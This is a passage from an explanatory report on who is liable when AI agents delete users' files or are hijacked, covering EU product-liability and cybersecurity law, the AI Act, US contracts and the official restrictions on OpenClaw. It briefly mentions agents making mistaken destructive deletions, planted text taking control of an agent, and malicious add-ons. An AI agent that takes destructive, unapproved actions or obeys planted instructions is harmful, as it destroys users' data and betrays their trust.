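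The maker's liability may fall if the photographer was partly at fault, as when a user negligently fails to install an update, the directive's own example. A court might take the same view of someone who gave an agent full access despite clear alternatives, though it is less obvious that having no backup contributed to the deletion. An outsider's involvement does not reduce the maker's liability. If a defect let planted text take control of the agent, the maker cannot pay the photographer less because an attacker was also responsible, even if nobody can find the attacker.

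A maker can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. That would be difficult to prove for mistaken deletions, because users have reported them publicly for more than two years.

### Progress in individual countries

A user normally cannot sue a company under an EU directive until her country has put it into national law. In June 2026, Jones Day found that only Hungary had adopted its legislation for the new Product Liability Directive, and that ten countries had published drafts. Germany published its act on 27 October. Ireland had still not published a draft on 4 December, five days before the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although the responsible department had said it would be on time.

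The United Kingdom is considering a similar change. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October that strict product liability should cover software and AI. The Commission's final report is due in late 2027, and the government would then decide whether to legislate.

### Security duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

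While the Product Liability Directive covers compensation after damage, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to build security into their products. Its requirements, reproduced in Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025), include a secure default configuration and a way to reset the product to its original state. Where relevant to the product's risks, makers must also protect data, commands and settings against changes the user has not authorised, and record important internal activity unless the user opts out.

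These requirements do not mention sandboxes or approval prompts, but a default that lets an agent change security settings without asking the user would be hard to reconcile with them. It is less clear whether a user who approves a line of shell script that deletes her pictures has "authorised" the deletion.

| Date | Duty under the Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Makers must report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents, including for products already on the market |
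| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties apply, including secure default settings |

The reporting duty is already in force. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited flaw or a severe incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited flaw, and within a month for a severe incident.

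The EU's Cyber Resilience Act would probably have required a report of the destructive instruction in Amazon Q's official release if it had happened after September 2026. An agent's mistaken deletion involves no attacker, so it is not an exploited flaw, and it may or may not count as a severe incident. The act may therefore not produce the count of accidental losses that researchers lack.

The act covers software that users install, but Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that software running remotely usually falls outside it. The act is therefore much more likely to cover Claude Code on a laptop than an agent that runs only on its maker's servers. Jones Day (2026) notes that the Commission's guidance on the act is not binding, though authorities are expected to consult it.

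From December 2027, the two laws will reinforce each other. If a user shows that an agent did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered, the court must presume that the agent was defective.

### How far the EU AI Act reaches

*The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) explains that the EU AI Act imposes stricter duties on riskier systems and leaves compensation to other laws. The act's high-risk category includes systems for selecting job applicants, assessing credit and running critical infrastructure. A general desktop agent is not high-risk merely because it can erase a disk, so the category's human oversight requirements normally do not apply to it. They may apply if a company uses the agent to rank job applicants.

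The act also requires makers of general-purpose models to document them, and makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. These duties might make an agent safer indirectly, but they do not entitle a user to compensation for a lost folder. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

### Liability and terms of service in the United States

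American users have no equivalent federal right to compensation for destroyed data. Product liability law is mainly state law that developed around physical goods, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot app proceed, but that case concerned a teenager's death. Many states also restrict such claims when the loss is purely financial, which is an obstacle for someone who has lost only files.

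Often the user can rely only on the contract, which the maker has written. OpenAI's consumer terms in 2025 offered the service "as is" and limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, however much data an agent had deleted. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce such limits, for instance after gross negligence. In the EU, a maker cannot use its terms to limit a claim under the Product Liability Directive.

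Computer-misuse law is more useful against attackers than against the makers of AI programs. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access or deliberately damage computers without authorisation, which fits the criminals behind the Nx attack but not accidental damage by an agent that the user installed herself. The act also expressly rules out private lawsuits under it for negligent software design.

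### No court decision on a user's losses

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have published a decision on a user's claim over files or hardware that an AI agent damaged. The German report *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* predicts that courts will have to work out when a software fault gives someone a right to compensation.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal held the airline responsible after its website's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case concerned a false statement and does not bind courts elsewhere, but a court would probably also reject a maker's argument that its agent was responsible for a deletion.

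### Voluntary guidance from NIST and OWASP

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been developing guidance on agent security. In January 2026 it asked for public comments on the risks and possible protections, and in February it announced an initiative on standards for agents. It has also been adapting its existing security controls to single agents and groups of agents. Private companies can generally choose whether to follow NIST's guidance.

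OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The list includes tool misuse, excessive privileges, unexpected code execution and people's tendency to trust an agent too readily. Following it is voluntary and does not prove that a product is safe.

In a dispute, a user might still cite such guidance to show that the maker should have known about a danger, which would support a negligence claim.

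### Official restrictions on OpenClaw

Some authorities have told people not to install an agent. In March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices about OpenClaw. The Straits Times' *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* reports, citing anonymous sources, that some notices banned it from office computers and from personal phones on the company's network, while others required approval before use. One source said the ban extended to the families of military personnel.

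The reason given was security. OpenClaw has broad access to private data and can communicate with the outside world, and researchers had already found malicious add-ons for it. The Straits Times adds a political concern, that Beijing might lose control over an important technology.

According to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, China also advised people who continued to use OpenClaw to install the latest official version, grant the fewest permissions possible and limit exposure to the internet. It told them not to deploy the program from an administrator account, turn off its logs or install skills that require passwords.

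Outside China, the Dutch data protection authority warned in February against using OpenClaw and similar agents on computers with sensitive data. Warnings about foreign products can also reflect political rivalry. *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Beijing called Claude Code a security back-door in July, while US House committees were investigating American companies that used cheap Chinese models.

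A ban is easy to understand, and it works even if an employee cannot tell whether a shell command is safe. On a bank's computer, where one mistake could expose thousands of customers, that may justify the lost convenience. But a ban blocks harmless tasks too, and staff who find the agent useful may move their work to a device that nobody monitors. A ban that names one product can also leave out others with the same access. Tencent, Alibaba and other Chinese companies were already offering their own versions of OpenClaw, and a district of Shenzhen proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for developing applications with it.

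For most home users, the official advice on permissions is more proportionate than a ban. But each user has to apply it correctly, whereas an employer can enforce a ban on every computer it manages.
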